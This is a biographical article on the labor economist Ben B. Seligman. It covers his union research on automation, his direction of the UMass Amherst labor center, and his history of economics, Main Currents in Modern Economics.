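# Ben B. Seligman: labor economist, union researcher and critic of automation

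## Who was Ben Seligman, and what kind of economist was he?

Ben B. Seligman (20 November 1912 – 23 October 1970) was an American labor economist who did research for the United Auto Workers and the Retail Clerks, both trade unions, and then directed the labor center at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He is known mainly for a very large history of modern economics (1962) and *Most Notorious Victory* (1966), a pessimistic study of automation, the use of machines that control their own operation and need little or no human attention.

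The main study of Seligman is *Automation, workers and union decline* (2008) by Donald Stabile, a former student. Stabile drew on union archives, Seligman's publications and, in a few places, his own memory of the seminar in the history of economic thought that Seligman was teaching when he died in the fall of 1970.

### From Newark to the unions

Stabile found little about Seligman's early years beyond the short entries Seligman supplied to the American Economic Association's membership lists. Seligman came from Newark, New Jersey. He graduated cum laude from Brooklyn College in 1934 and took a master's degree at Columbia University in 1936. In 1940–41 he taught high school and continued his studies at the New School for Social Research in New York, but Stabile records no further degree.

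From 1942 to 1945 Seligman was a commodity analyst at the Office of Price Administration, the federal agency that ran wartime price controls and rationing. A University of Massachusetts English professor, writing in First of the Month, remembered him as a New Dealer who had been important in labor legislation in Washington. His job at the price agency is the only federal one in Stabile's outline, so the professor may have merged it with the testimony Seligman later gave to Congress for the Retail Clerks.

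After a year as managing editor of the journal *Labor and Nation* (1945–46), he spent seven years as economist for the Council of Jewish Federations, also lecturing at Brooklyn College for two of them. His statistical work included an estimate of the American Jewish population for the *American Jewish Year Book*. The Census Bureau had counted religious bodies in 1926 and 1936 but not in 1946, so Seligman and Alvin Chenkin used questionnaires and projections. JTA's *Survey Shows over 5,000,000 Jews in U.S* reported the result, with more than 40 percent of the total living in New York City. From 1953 to 1955 he directed community services for the Jewish Labor Committee, which had roots in the Jewish trade unions.

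Throughout these years he also wrote for magazines, including pieces on wartime profits for *The New Republic* in 1943 and on the propaganda of the National Association of Manufacturers in 1945, and later pieces for *Commentary* and *Dissent*. When the Auto Workers hired him in 1956, he was in his forties and had two decades of economics behind him. Stabile thinks it matters that Seligman had formed his outlook before he went to work for a union. Most economists of his school studied unions as friendly outsiders, as Seligman himself had done for twenty years before joining the Auto Workers.

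### An institutionalist with a taste for theory

The school was institutional economics, which descends from Thorstein Veblen and John R. Commons and explains economic behavior through social institutions that change over time, such as corporations, laws, unions and habits of thought. Its usual rival is the marginal utility tradition, which explains prices by the choices of individuals who weigh the value of one more unit of a good against its cost. To explain low wages in a garment shop, a marginalist starts with the supply of workers and the value of what each additional worker produces. An institutionalist also asks what the law lets a union do, who has more bargaining power, and how these arrangements came about.

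Columbia in the 1930s was a good place to learn institutional economics, since Wesley Clair Mitchell, John Maurice Clark, Joseph Dorfman and Rexford Tugwell, the major institutionalists of the day, all taught there. Stabile, however, dates Seligman's allegiance to institutionalism to his early days in college. In *Main Currents in Modern Economics* (1962), Seligman gave the institutionalists 125 pages, the longest chapter in the book. The economist Robert Lekachman, in his 1963 review, *Economics in the Mainstream*, listed among the book's strengths that its author "boldly affiliates himself with American institutionalism". S. M. Miller, in his review, *A Guide to Economic Thinking* (1964), quoted Seligman's view that economics is first of all a social science, "a study of human action in a complex environment".

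Institutionalists were known for piling up facts and neglecting theory, and Seligman objected to that. In 1967 he described himself as an institutionalist who "happens to have a high regard for theory", provided that the theory contributed to a general account of human behavior. But he never set out such a theory of his own in one place. Stabile pieces his position together from his comments on four other thinkers, so the result is partly Stabile's construction.

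On Stabile's reading, Seligman's first influence was Veblen, from whom he took the contrast between business (making money) and industry (making goods), the idea of cumulative causation, and a lasting mistrust of business values, above all when unions adopted them. Veblen held that people have an instinct of workmanship, which draws them to useful work, a predatory instinct, which draws them to take what others have made, and an idle curiosity that leads to science. He thought modern life feeds these instincts unequally, with people in finance picking up the values of money-making and people who work with technology picking up the values of production. Business and industry can therefore easily conflict. Cumulative causation means that every change in tools or customs alters the conditions for the next change, in a process with no fixed destination.

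Seligman could not accept Veblen's hope for the machine. Veblen argued that machine work rids workers of superstition and teaches them to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect. The machine, he wrote, "compels the adaptation of the workman to his work", and he largely welcomed this. He thought these workers would begin to doubt their bosses' financial wisdom and ask what society needed from its factories. At first Veblen expected unions to be part of the change, but he later concluded that the craft unions of the American Federation of Labor were out for money like any other business.

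Stabile argues that Seligman must have rejected Veblen's account of the machine because it treats workers as passive receivers of conditioning. This is an inference, but a safe one. By 1966 Seligman was writing that automated work turns the people in it into "mere automatons", which contradicts Veblen's picture of the machinist as clear-eyed.

Seligman took a more practical idea from Commons, who had worked in a union printing shop as a student. Commons thought the important actors in a modern economy were organized groups. In his view, corporations, unions and government negotiate until they reach terms that all can live with, which he called "reasonable value". Government can mediate, for instance by regulating a public utility or setting up an arbitration board. Workers, who are weak individually, take part in the negotiation through unions. Seligman made Commons his standard for labor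 history because Commons had tried to show how unions grew out of "certain economic, social, and legal impulses".

Robert Hoxie is much less famous than either, though the publisher Routledge lists him among six authors who created and defined the American institutionalist tradition. He began as a conventional economist, came under Veblen's influence, and tried to apply Veblen's instincts to trade unions. When that failed, he went to talk to union leaders, which Veblen had not done, and identified four types of union. Business unions mainly seek better pay and conditions for their own members. Uplift unions seek these too, but also their members' education and wider social improvement. Revolutionary unions aim to replace the capitalist order. Predatory unions, as Stabile uses the term, grow at the expense of other unions. Which type a union became depended on its leaders' characters and the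 market they bargained in, so a leader with ideals could make a difference. Seligman liked that idea and noted Hoxie's "great sympathy" for unionists moved by idealism.

Marx was the fourth, and Seligman took from him most selectively. He had no use for the labor theory of value, the doctrine that the value of goods derives from the labor needed to make them, and he saw contradictions in Marx's theory of profit and in his prediction of growing misery among workers. He made fun of die-hard Marxists who answered hard questions by saying that Marx was a genius. Yet he thought Marx had asked the right questions about technological change, the capitalist's passion for accumulation and the causes of unemployment. Lekachman wrote that Seligman was "obviously not a Marxist in the current political sense of the word", but that he admired the Marxist vision of history.

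He kept the idea of alienation, by which he meant losing control of one's work and no longer finding meaning in it. In a 1965 essay he wrote that the basic question for a worker is "the shape and form his work assumes". In his view, a craftsman with simple tools could mold his material directly, turn a piece of nature into a human product and take pride in it, and he called this the "true social condition" of man. In a footnote he cited Marx's early manuscript on alienated labor. He also drew on Sigmund Freud and Hannah Arendt, and Stabile remembers him crediting the philosopher Herbert Marcuse in the 1970 seminar.

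Stabile points out that Seligman changed the concept of alienation he borrowed from Marx. Marx traced alienation to ownership, because workers do not control the factories and tools they use or what they make with them. Seligman traced it to the work itself and the technology that shapes it. In Seligman's version, a union contract or a different machine might therefore reduce alienation without a change in ownership, whereas in Marx's, a better job under the same owner would still be alienating.

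### David Gordin and the purpose of unions

"Portrait of a labor leader" (1945) applies these ideas to the career of David Gordin, a middle-ranking union official born in Russia in the early 1880s. As a young man, Gordin was exiled to Siberia for revolutionary activity. His family got him to the United States, where he worked in New York sweatshops and joined a union to fight for social justice. He soon found that American unions cared more about protecting their members' position in the industry, and he rose through the ranks by adapting to that.

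Seligman wrote about Gordin's change of view wryly but not cruelly. He warned readers that Gordin would not accept that he had given up his faith; Gordin said he had only adapted it to "the changing tides of history". Forty years earlier, Gordin had believed in uplift unionism and had seen unions as the carriers of a socialist civilization. Now he thought a union existed for "job protection within a capitalistic framework". He compared it to a corporation in which the members are the stockholders and the officers are the board of directors, and the stockholders are happy as long as the board pays dividends.

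In Stabile's reading, Gordin passes through three of Hoxie's types, from revolutionary to uplift to business unionism. The last two clearly fit. The first fits more loosely, since Gordin's revolutionary work was against the tsar and Seligman already uses the word "uplift" to describe Gordin's early union days. That word is also evidence of Hoxie's influence on Seligman, because it shows Seligman using Hoxie's vocabulary in print in 1945, twenty-five years before the seminar. The influence would otherwise be easier to doubt, since Stabile admits that he rests the claim partly on his memory of the seminar, and in the contents of Seligman's *Main currents in modern economics* (2020 reissue) Veblen and Commons each have a section to themselves, while Hoxie shares one with three other economists.

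Gordin was content with what he had become. Stabile thinks the story troubled Seligman, and a later article, "Needle Trades Unionism", supports this. There Seligman regretted "the gradual decline of the typical Jewish trade union", which had looked after its members' education and welfare as well as their wages. He had the garment unions in mind, and he showed his affection for them again in *He Grew With His Union* (1957), a warm review of Max Danish's biography of David Dubinsky, president of the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union. Danish had edited the union's newspaper. He and Dubinsky had both come from tsarist Russia as youngsters, and Danish had taken night classes until he earned a law degree. Seligman remarked that many garment workers had satisfied the same hunger for education. He was critical of the Communists, and in the same review he blamed their "incompetence", along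 with the Depression, for nearly wrecking the trade before Dubinsky rebuilt it.

Stabile sums up the ideal by saying that unions should build workers' "capabilities", their power to act effectively at work and as citizens. The term comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose 1999 book Stabile cites. It fits reasonably well but is not Seligman's own. Seligman said more plainly, in language closer to Hoxie's, that a union should educate its members and prepare them for a larger part in society, as well as raise their pay.

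Seligman defended unions when other writers complained that they had grown too businesslike. In "New views on labor", a review of three books, he wrote that unions had become "precisely the kind of business organization" that American workers and the public had wanted. Members who skipped union meetings also skipped church, the lodge and the parent-teacher association, he argued, so there was no reason to expect more devotion to the union.

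The regret and the defense are partly compatible. Seligman could wish that unions were better and still think, as an institutionalist would, that it was unfair to blame their officers for conditions imposed by the market, the law and American habits. But this is hard to reconcile with what he admired in Hoxie. If leaders can choose uplift, then Gordin and his colleagues deserve some of the blame for their choice. On the other hand, if the members only ever wanted dividends, it is hard to see who would have followed a leader who offered something else. Seligman does not seem to have resolved this, but he kept asking for more: "Labor needs to develop a social and political image which will be uniquely labor's." He wanted a program that would show how labor's needs matched those of society as a whole.

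### "An old-fashioned socialist intellectual"

Seligman was a friend of Harvey Swados, a novelist who had worked in factories and written stories about the assembly line. In the late 1960s Seligman helped Swados get a teaching job at Amherst, phoning the English professor who recalls Seligman in First of the Month. After Seligman died, Swados wrote a tribute, *Ben Seligman* (Dissent, February 1971), which begins by calling him "an old-fashioned socialist intellectual".

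Swados explained the phrase by writing that plenty of old-fashioned intellectuals had stopped caring about socialist fraternity, and that plenty of self-described socialists betrayed it by restricting brotherhood to some elite. Seligman had done neither. The phrase was praise for Seligman's loyalties and doesn't imply that he favored any particular scheme for running the economy.

Stabile finds it hard, at first glance, to see what the label refers to, because nothing in the writings he reviewed relates directly to socialism. In them he found Seligman to be a progressive unionist who did not support capitalism but was willing to have unions improve it.

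Seligman's associations make the label less odd. Miller called him a veteran contributor to *Dissent*, and *Steady Work*, Maurice Isserman's history of the magazine, quotes its editors' 1954 promise to write in "the tradition of democratic socialism". Seligman may have been more radical earlier. The professor in First of the Month believed that he and Swados knew each other from their "Shachtmanite days", in the circle around Max Shachtman, who led a breakaway group of American Trotskyists called the Workers Party. Swados had certainly been a member, but the professor's tentative memory is the only evidence for Seligman's involvement. Stabile doubts that Seligman was ever a Marxist, since he rejected so much of Marx's economics in *Main Currents*. But Seligman was forty-nine when he published that book, so it is weak evidence of his politics at twenty-seven.

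Stabile also overlooks evidence in his own article. The portrait of Gordin is about socialism throughout. Gordin is a socialist who stays in the labor movement for forty years and has to decide how many of his socialist beliefs he can keep.

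## What did he do for the unions and the labor center at Amherst?

Seligman entered the labor movement in 1956, when the United Auto Workers hired him as an international affairs analyst. He stayed for about a year. Stabile searched the union's archives for records of his work there and found little besides one memorandum, which is useful because it was Seligman's first writing on automation.

### The memorandum to Victor Reuther

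On 17 April 1957 he sent seven pages of "Data on Automation" to Victor Reuther, a senior official and the brother of the union's president. He began with Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, where machine tools carried out more than 500 boring, drilling, milling and similar operations without human help. Ford had synchronized the operations so that the line moved evenly. It had also set the machines to run a fixed number of times, based on how quickly the tools wore out, so nobody needed to watch them until the tools had to be changed.

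On one part of the line, 25 men now did work that had taken 117. Output per worker rose far more for rocker arm supports, which are parts of the mechanism that opens an engine's valves. Five workers at two machines had made 38 pieces an hour. After automation, one worker made 750 an hour, about 99 times the earlier output per worker.

That figure is a poor guide to the plant as a whole. If making these supports had taken 1 percent of the plant's labor, even a 99-fold improvement would have cut the total by just under 1 percent. Ford also gained nothing by making supports faster than it could make the engines they went into, and the count may leave out the people needed to install and repair the new machines. The drop from 117 men to 25 is a better guide because it covers a longer stretch of the line, but it still leaves out most of the plant. It also doesn't show what happened to the other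 92 men, whom Ford could have laid off or moved to different work.

Most of the remaining pages described cases from other industries. Seligman ended with questions that Reuther would want to discuss, including the high cost of installing and maintaining the equipment, the need for more highly skilled workers, the effect on employment and the "pollyannaish attitudes of some business men". So the memorandum was a briefing to prepare a union officer to argue with people who had their own figures. Stabile points out that Seligman returned to the same questions in his 1966 book on automation.

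### Research director for the Retail Clerks

Later in 1957 Seligman became director of education and research at the Retail Clerks International Association, the union of store workers, and he stayed for eight years. The union's archives contain no account of how he got the job, but they hold many records of his work there.

Much of his work for the union was groundwork for bargaining. In November 1958 he produced a report on Sears Roebuck, and a month later one on six food-store chains, including Winn-Dixie and Grand Union. A union needs this kind of research to judge what an employer can afford. He also built a computerized database of the terms in contracts that the union's locals had negotiated. A local that wanted higher pay for Sunday work could use it to find out which other locals already had it. By the end of September 1957, five months after the Reuther memorandum, he was writing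 to the union's president, James A. Suffridge, about this "IBM Contract Analysis System."

As education director, he set up seminars in economics, political science and sociology for the union's staff, its executives and members of its locals. Sociology doesn't directly help a union negotiate grocery clerks' wages, so the seminars look like a small example of what Hoxie called uplift unionism in a union whose main business was pay.

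Other duties took him to Washington. He sat on a Labor Department advisory committee that tried to improve the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, and on the board of the Federal Statistics Users Conference, which represented researchers in business, labor and nonprofit organizations. In April 1961 he submitted a statement about the conference to a House appropriations subcommittee. The work mattered because unions and employers both argued from federal figures on wages and prices, and gaps in them could hurt either side.

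He was also a member of the National Equal Pay Commission. Stabile cites minutes from November 1964, more than a year after the Equal Pay Act became law, but does not describe what Seligman contributed. Murray Plopper, a vice president of the Retail Clerks, also represented the union on equal pay. His statement is listed in the contents of the US Congress record of a Senate committee's 1962 hearings on the subject.

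### The 1960 report on automation in stores

On 15 December 1959 Seligman wrote to Suffridge about a *Wall Street Journal* article on a new device for checkout counters that he thought might "pose a serious employment problem in our field" within a couple of years. Suffridge seems to have agreed, because by July 1960 Seligman had finished a 27-page report, "Automation in Retailing and Distribution".

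Seligman started with a special issue of the *Journal of Retailing*, whose contributors expected automation to arrive quickly and cut stores' labor costs. Stores were using it mostly for record-keeping and inventory control, though some had begun to use it in warehouses for durable goods and in the back rooms of groceries. Seligman looked further ahead, to a grocery store where a machine would scan purchases at the checkout without a cashier. Shoppers would have to get used to taking standard appliances off the shelf and buying meat in shrink-wrap, and he had no doubt they would.

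He complained that the journal's contributors had forgotten the people who had spent "two or three decades of their creative, active lives" in retailing. Automated cash registers had already cut the time needed to process a customer by a third. A store with the same number of customers could therefore cut its cashier hours, though by less than a third, because cashiers also spend time waiting for customers.

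Seligman was equally concerned about the clerks who would keep their jobs. He quoted a retailing executive who said that automatic retailing "takes the fun out of work" and that people like to feel in control of an operation, even when they make mistakes. Seligman saw this as alienation and liked that a manager had described it. The quotation helped his case because an employer had nothing to gain by exaggerating the clerks' unhappiness. But it was one executive's opinion of how clerks felt, and a survey of the clerks would have been better evidence.

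In the report, Seligman accepted that automation would bring benefits in the long run, and he wanted unions to work with managements that recognized the problems it caused in the short run. He cited the "automation fund" at the meatpacker Armour & Co., which the company and its unions had written into their contract to help workers adjust.

His other proposal, which the union's General Executive Board supported, was a shorter week at the same pay. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 35 would raise the hourly wage by about 14 percent. A store can afford this if output per hour has risen as much, and the clerks in effect take their share of the gain as free time. Seligman argued that people with more time for their families, education and communities would also be more productive. But the proposal was limited as a way of saving jobs. Where new registers had removed a third of the cashiers' work,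 by Seligman's own figures, the week would have to fall below 27 hours to keep every cashier employed.

### From bargaining to Congress

Seligman lost confidence in collective bargaining fairly soon. At a seminar for white-collar unions in Princeton in September 1961, he said the experience so far was not "especially encouraging". Where the Retail Clerks represented a large share of store workers, they had won contracts that protected jobs, but elsewhere they had much less bargaining power. He was already calling for a national "labor mobility policy" to help workers move to new jobs.

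In "Man, Work and the Automated Feast", a 1962 article in *Commentary* that reused material from the Reuther memorandum, he called automation an "approaching catastrophe" for unions. It would reduce their membership by displacing workers, and it helped companies move plants to towns where unions were weak. This was a serious problem for his 1960 program, which assumed the union would still be strong enough to demand a fund or a shorter week.

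By 1964 he wanted the federal government to step in. He explained why in a statement for the Retail Clerks, printed in the US Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing on bills to create a national commission on automation. He wrote that bargaining had been "unequal to the task", and that severance pay, early retirement and transfers between plants helped only "the worker who is still on the inside", not someone who had lost a job two years earlier or a young person just out of school. In 1960 he had held up a meatpacker's contract as a model, but he now listed meatpacking among the industries where bargaining had not done well.

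Seligman also thought the government had a duty to act because it had paid for much of the new technology. It had supplied two-thirds of the $16 billion that the country spent on research and development in 1962–63. His history went back to the irrigation works of Asia, and traced the computer from Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which the British government had helped to fund, through the aiming of naval guns to SAGE, the American air defense computer network. His union research and magazine writing often overlapped, and he reused the passage on research spending almost word for word in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary in June 1964.

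The statement's main economic argument was that the economy had to provide 3.6 million jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and wasn't doing so. Output per worker had been rising by 3.6 percent a year since 1960. With a private labor force of about 60 million, the country could produce the same amount with about 2.1 million fewer workers each year. Meanwhile, 1.5 million young people were entering the labor force annually.

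The sum is correct, but 3.6 million is 6 percent of 60 million, so Seligman had shown only that output needed to grow by about 6 percent a year. He replied that national output had grown that much in recent years without producing many new jobs. But he was measuring it in current dollars, which count rising prices as growth. Real growth had been slower, and the President's Council of Economic Advisers blamed slow growth for unemployment. The Council wanted to raise demand through measures such as the tax cut that Congress had recently passed.

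Seligman's better argument against the Council concerned which workers could fill the available jobs. He doubted that more spending would help workers whose skills were no longer in demand, which economists call structural unemployment. When the Council cited the "proven capacity" of a free labor market to match workers with jobs, he called this "more an article of faith than a scientific statement" and pointed to unemployed miners and packinghouse workers. He also broke down the 4.3 million jobs that the country had added outside farming between 1957 and 1963. Direct government employment accounted for 46 percent, while full-time jobs that private industry had created by its own efforts accounted for only 5 percent, or about 215,000. A displaced factory worker probably lacked the skills for the government jobs. These figures support his claim that the new jobs didn't suit the people who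 needed them, but they don't show that automation was why private industry had added so few.

He asked only for a commission to gather the information about automation scattered across many agencies and suggest what to do. Several professors who wrote to the subcommittee preferred Senator Philip Hart's bill, which called for a smaller commission of outside experts, to Senator Hubert Humphrey's, whose commission would have included officials and members of Congress. Seligman praised both bills and urged quick passage.

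He had been much less restrained in March, when he signed the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964) along with the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the writer Michael Harrington and the student activist Tom Hayden. The signers warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless the country adopted radically new policies. The two documents are compatible, since someone who expects a disaster can still want a commission to study it. But they suggest that he adjusted his tone to his audience, and that the union's statement to the Senate may not show how worried he was.

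Congress created the commission that year. Around the time of its first formal meeting, the Detroit Free Press reported that it had 14 members and $800,000 to spend. One member, the sociologist Daniel Bell, said of automation and jobs, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it". Seligman had made much the same point to the Senate. On 30 April 1965 the commission's executive secretary, Garth Mangum, testified at a hearing of the US Congress (1965) alongside the research director of Seligman's former union, the Auto Workers.

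### The labor center at Amherst

In 1965 Seligman left the Retail Clerks for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he became a professor of economics and the first director of the Labor Relations and Research Center. The university had planned the center with an advisory council of professors, members of the state labor federation and delegates from the education department of the AFL–CIO, the national federation of unions. It wanted the center to offer graduate study, teach union members and publish research.

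The council thought a doctorate desirable, but it cared more about finding a director who could get along with academics, win "the cooperation of labor leaders as well as workers" and bring real enthusiasm to the job. This was probably because the center relied on unions to send members to its courses, and union officers would not have sent them to a professor they distrusted. Seligman suited the council very well, since he had a master's degree and a long list of publications and had worked for unions for nearly a decade. The university's archives do not record how the search committee settled on him.

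Seligman described the program in the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review* in 1966. Students took 36 credits for a Master of Science in Labor Studies. They did a research project in their first year and an internship the following summer, then worked on the center's teaching program for union members. Graduates would therefore have had some experience of each kind of work Seligman had done for the Retail Clerks. For union members, two assistant directors developed practical "tool-type" courses, and the center also offered broader courses on social issues and on the history and philosophy of unions. A public university was now providing the kind of education that Seligman had long thought unions should provide.

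The center also hired Solomon Barkin, who had spent 25 years with the Textile Workers Union and then five in Paris as director of research for the OECD, an organization of industrialized countries. According to Stabile, having two economists with union experience set Amherst apart from the older labor centers at Wisconsin and Cornell. Barkin shared Seligman's broad approach to economics and had published a study of the labor movement's decline in 1961. He went on to write many of the center's research publications over the next two decades.

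Stabile believes that Seligman could not have written his book on automation without the research time the university gave him, but the dates make this a little doubtful. The book came out in 1966, about a year after he arrived, and drew on work he had done for the unions. He had also published his very long history of economics while running a department at the Retail Clerks. Amherst may have mattered more for the several books that followed.

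During these years Seligman took a leading part in forming the Association for Evolutionary Economics, an organization for institutional economists. In 1970 it gave him its Veblen–Commons Award for his lifetime of scholarship. He died on 23 October that year, aged 57.

Stabile writes that Seligman's death ended the effort to make Amherst a center for institutional economics. The labor center survived, but by April 1972 its courses for union members had moved to Boston under a new Institute for Labor Affairs, while graduate study and research stayed at Amherst, according to a report in the *ILR Review*, *University of Massachusetts Labor Relations and Research Center* (1972). The projects in the report tend to concern law and administration, including a book on the National Labor Relations Board and a study of how to speed up payments in industrial-accident cases.

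Decades later, the center was again running both graduate programs and training for unions when its director, Eve Weinbaum, said the university had abruptly pushed her out. She also protested cuts to teaching funds and threats to the faculty's independence, according to In These Times' *The Fight to Save UMass Labor Center Is a Fight for Worker Power*. The UMass Amherst Labor Center is still open, and its *Full-time Faculty & Staff* page lists a lawyer who has taught labor and employment law there since 1999 and, under "Labor and the U.S. Economy", a historian and economist with a doctorate from the university's economics department.

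## What did he argue in his history of modern economics and his other books?

Seligman wrote *Main Currents in Modern Economics*, his history of economic thought since 1870, while running a department at the Retail Clerks. The first edition, published in 1962, has 887 pages, including 79 pages of notes.

His foreword, which Miller quoted, set out the thesis that economics should be "a study of the relationships between men", but that economists had spent most of their effort on how people relate to goods and how goods relate to each other. A shopper's choice between coffee and tea is a relationship between a person and goods, the amount of steel that goes into a car is a relationship between goods, and a wage is a relationship between an employer and a worker. Seligman accepted that economists needed technical skill, but he complained that the profession had "bogged itself down in technical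 refinements" and rarely got beyond them.

Miller thought it "no accident" that the title echoed Vernon Parrington's *Main Currents in American Thought*, a 1920s history of American writing by an author who openly took sides. Seligman took sides too. He divided the book into three parts according to the economists' approach, and each part runs chronologically. The reader therefore meets John Kenneth Galbraith, who was still in mid-career in 1962, before William Stanley Jevons, who published his main work in 1871.

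### The revolt against formalism

In the title of the first part, "formalism" means deriving economic laws from a few general assumptions, such as self-interest, and applying them to every time and place. The German historical school rebelled against this in the 1870s. Gustav von Schmoller, Werner Sombart and Max Weber held that economic behavior differs between periods and countries, so economists have to study its history. A formalist might explain profits in 1500 and 1900 with the same theory, whereas Weber asked how people had come to treat making money as a duty. Seligman put the English historian R. H. Tawney in the same chapter.

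The socialists come next, from Marx through the German revisionists, who expected socialism to arrive by gradual reform, to Rosa Luxemburg, Lenin and the Soviet planners. One section covers the "transformation problem" in Marx's economics. Suppose two firms employ the same amount of labor but one owns far more machinery. If profit comes only from labor, and goods sell in proportion to the labor in them, both firms make the same profit, so the firm with more machinery earns a lower rate of return. Competition should even out those rates, so prices have to depart from labor values, and critics asked whether Marx could consistently derive prices from those values. Seligman did not accept the labor theory, but he defended Marx against readers who saw him as a strict economic determinist. Stabile reports that Seligman pointed to early writings in which Marx said noneconomic factors helped shape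 behavior.

The last and longest chapter of this part covers the American institutionalists, Seligman's own school. He discussed Veblen, Commons, Wesley Clair Mitchell, John Maurice Clark and Galbraith, and included the Englishman John A. Hobson as a foreign member. He was sometimes critical of them. He headed the section on Mitchell, who taught at Columbia when Seligman studied there, "Empiricism without Theory". The heading closely resembles "Measurement Without Theory", the title of a well-known 1947 attack on Mitchell's work by the mathematical economist Tjalling Koopmans. Seligman seems to have agreed with technicians such as Koopmans that Mitchell's work lacked theory.

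### The reaffirmation of tradition

The second part begins with the marginal utility economists: Jevons in England, Carl Menger and his Austrian followers, and John Bates Clark in the United States, whose son, John Maurice Clark, appears in the first part. Seligman then traced the Austrian school to the free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich von Hayek. He headed his discussion of Mises "Libertarianism in Extremis" and gave Hayek a politer heading.

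Seligman then turns to the theorists of general equilibrium, who study all markets at once. A bad coffee harvest raises the price of coffee, some people switch to tea, and the price of tea rises, which affects other markets in turn. Léon Walras wrote an equation for each market and looked for a set of prices that would balance supply and demand in all of them together. Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson developed the theory. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others. If a dollar's worth of cars takes 20 cents of steel, and a dollar's worth of steel takes 10 cents of coal, an extra $100 of cars needs at least $20 of steel and $2 of coal. Seligman thought such relationships between goods got too much attention. They can still matter to people, since a union could use the same table to estimate how many steelworkers would lose their jobs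 in a bad year for cars.

The British chapter begins with Henry Sidgwick, Philip Wicksteed and Francis Edgeworth, then turns to Alfred Marshall, who usually analyzed one market at a time and held the rest constant. A. C. Pigou, Dennis Robertson and Ralph Hawtrey come next, followed by Lionel Robbins and G. L. S. Shackle. Robbins is the clearest opponent of Seligman's thesis. He defined economics as the study of how people choose when their means are scarce and have more than one use. That definition covers even a man alone on an island who has to choose between fishing and building a hut, while Seligman's leaves little economics to study there until another person arrives.

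According to the publisher's description, Seligman dismissed Shackle's work on uncertainty and objected that it used a continuous function, which changes smoothly, rather than one that could jump.

### The thrust toward technique

The third part opens with a chapter on the Swedes, including Knut Wicksell, Gustav Cassel, Bertil Ohlin and Gunnar Myrdal. They weren't pure technicians, and Miller described them as economists who tried to connect theory with practice. Myrdal, who later signed *The Triple Revolution* with Seligman, argued that economists' values get into their theories. A chapter on the Americans moves from radicals such as Richard Ely to Irving Fisher, Frank Knight and Milton Friedman. Seligman labeled Knight's section "Abstractionism" and Friedman's "Theory as Ideology".

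He called the last chapter "From Realism to Technique". It begins with Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that innovators upset established businesses with new products and methods. It then covers Joan Robinson's and Edward Chamberlin's theories of markets between monopoly and perfect competition, followed by John Maynard Keynes, who attributed mass unemployment to too little total spending. The chapter ends with game theory and linear programming, under the heading "The Ultimate in Technique".

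Linear programming illustrates his argument well. A furniture shop can use it to work out how many tables and chairs to make with 40 hours of labor and a fixed stock of wood. But the method takes the 40 hours as given, and a union economist would want to know who set that limit and whether it could change.

Seligman was right that economists absorbed in technique can lose sight of people, but this criticism fits game theory badly. Game theory is the study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do, such as wage bargaining, so it covers the very relationships between people that Seligman wanted economists to study. Robinson also used formal theory to show how an employer with few competitors can pay workers less than they add to the firm's revenue, which is a result about power. These cases suggest that the choice of question matters more than the amount of mathematics.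 Seligman's own 1964 testimony to the Senate would have been better with a little more technique, because it gave growth figures in current dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation.

### How reviewers received the book

Lekachman compared *Main Currents* with Schumpeter's *History of Economic Analysis*, which treats the history of economics as the refinement of its theories. George Stigler of the University of Chicago took a similar view. A history of that kind judges economists by the tools they left for others to use, so it would probably give Leontief a long entry and Commons a short one. Seligman gave Commons a full section for explaining how unions, corporations and governments deal with one another. The historical school, the socialists and the institutionalists together take up 253 pages, about a third of his main text.

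Lekachman conceded that the average professional economist probably gains more from Schumpeter's approach, because it shows how present methods came about. But he thought that only economists could read such a history, and that treating economics as technique cut it off from sociology, psychology and history. An economist with no interest in those subjects, he argued, would probably be "incapable of dealing with economic power". He also reminded readers that the institutionalists' followers from Wisconsin had heavily influenced the New Deal. That influence is a good reason for Seligman to have given the school so much space, even if it failed to add to price theory.

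Lekachman judged the sections on Veblen, Commons and Clark "first-class" and those on Hicks, Knight and Friedman less satisfactory, because Seligman had less sympathy with the last three and because he or his publisher had left out all diagrams and formulas. The missing diagrams are a convincing reason for Hicks, who analyzed a shopper's preferences with curves that join all the combinations of two goods the shopper likes equally well. The slope of a curve shows how much of one good the shopper would give up for a little more of the other, which is easy to see in a drawing but tedious to explain in prose. The omission explains less about the section on Knight, who wrote his best-known book mostly in words, so lack of sympathy is the likelier reason in his case. Even so, Lekachman found Seligman a conscientious guide to the abstract theorists and recommended the book as a reference work, though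 not for reading in one sitting.

Miller, in *Dissent*, liked the book's clarity and hoped that the section on Commons would rescue him from "unfortunate oblivion". He mainly complained that Seligman had written about economists one after another and had not said enough about where economics as a whole was going. This criticism is fair, because the book has a definite thesis but readers have to gather much of the argument from the order of the chapters and their headings.

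Both reviewers wrote for political magazines and shared Seligman's doubts about narrow economics. Seligman himself also wrote for Miller's magazine. Samuel Hollander, who became a prominent historian of classical economics, reviewed the book in a leading professional journal, the *Journal of Political Economy*, in December 1963. Hollander's *CV (June 2026)* lists the review first among his shorter reviews.

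Quadrangle Books published the book in paperback in 1971, with a preface by Galbraith and a separate volume for each of its three parts. The split must have made the book easier to assign to students, but someone who bought only the third volume would have read about technique without reading about the revolt against it. E. Ray Canterbery introduced a later reissue, which Routledge published electronically in 2020. He thought that in some respects only the names of the players had changed since 1962.

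### The papers on method

Seligman continued the argument in the profession's own journals. "On the Question of Operationalism", published in the *American Economic Review* in March 1967, took up the doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Samuelson had popularized a version of this in economics by asking for theorems that data could in principle refute. The doctrine rules out empty talk, but economists who follow it may stop thinking about whatever the measurement misses. Official American statistics, for example, count people without jobs as unemployed only if they have looked for work recently, so a jobless miner who gives up looking is no longer counted. Seligman declared his high regard for theory in the paper, but he wanted it to offer "insights into economics as a social science", a broader test than whether data could refute it.

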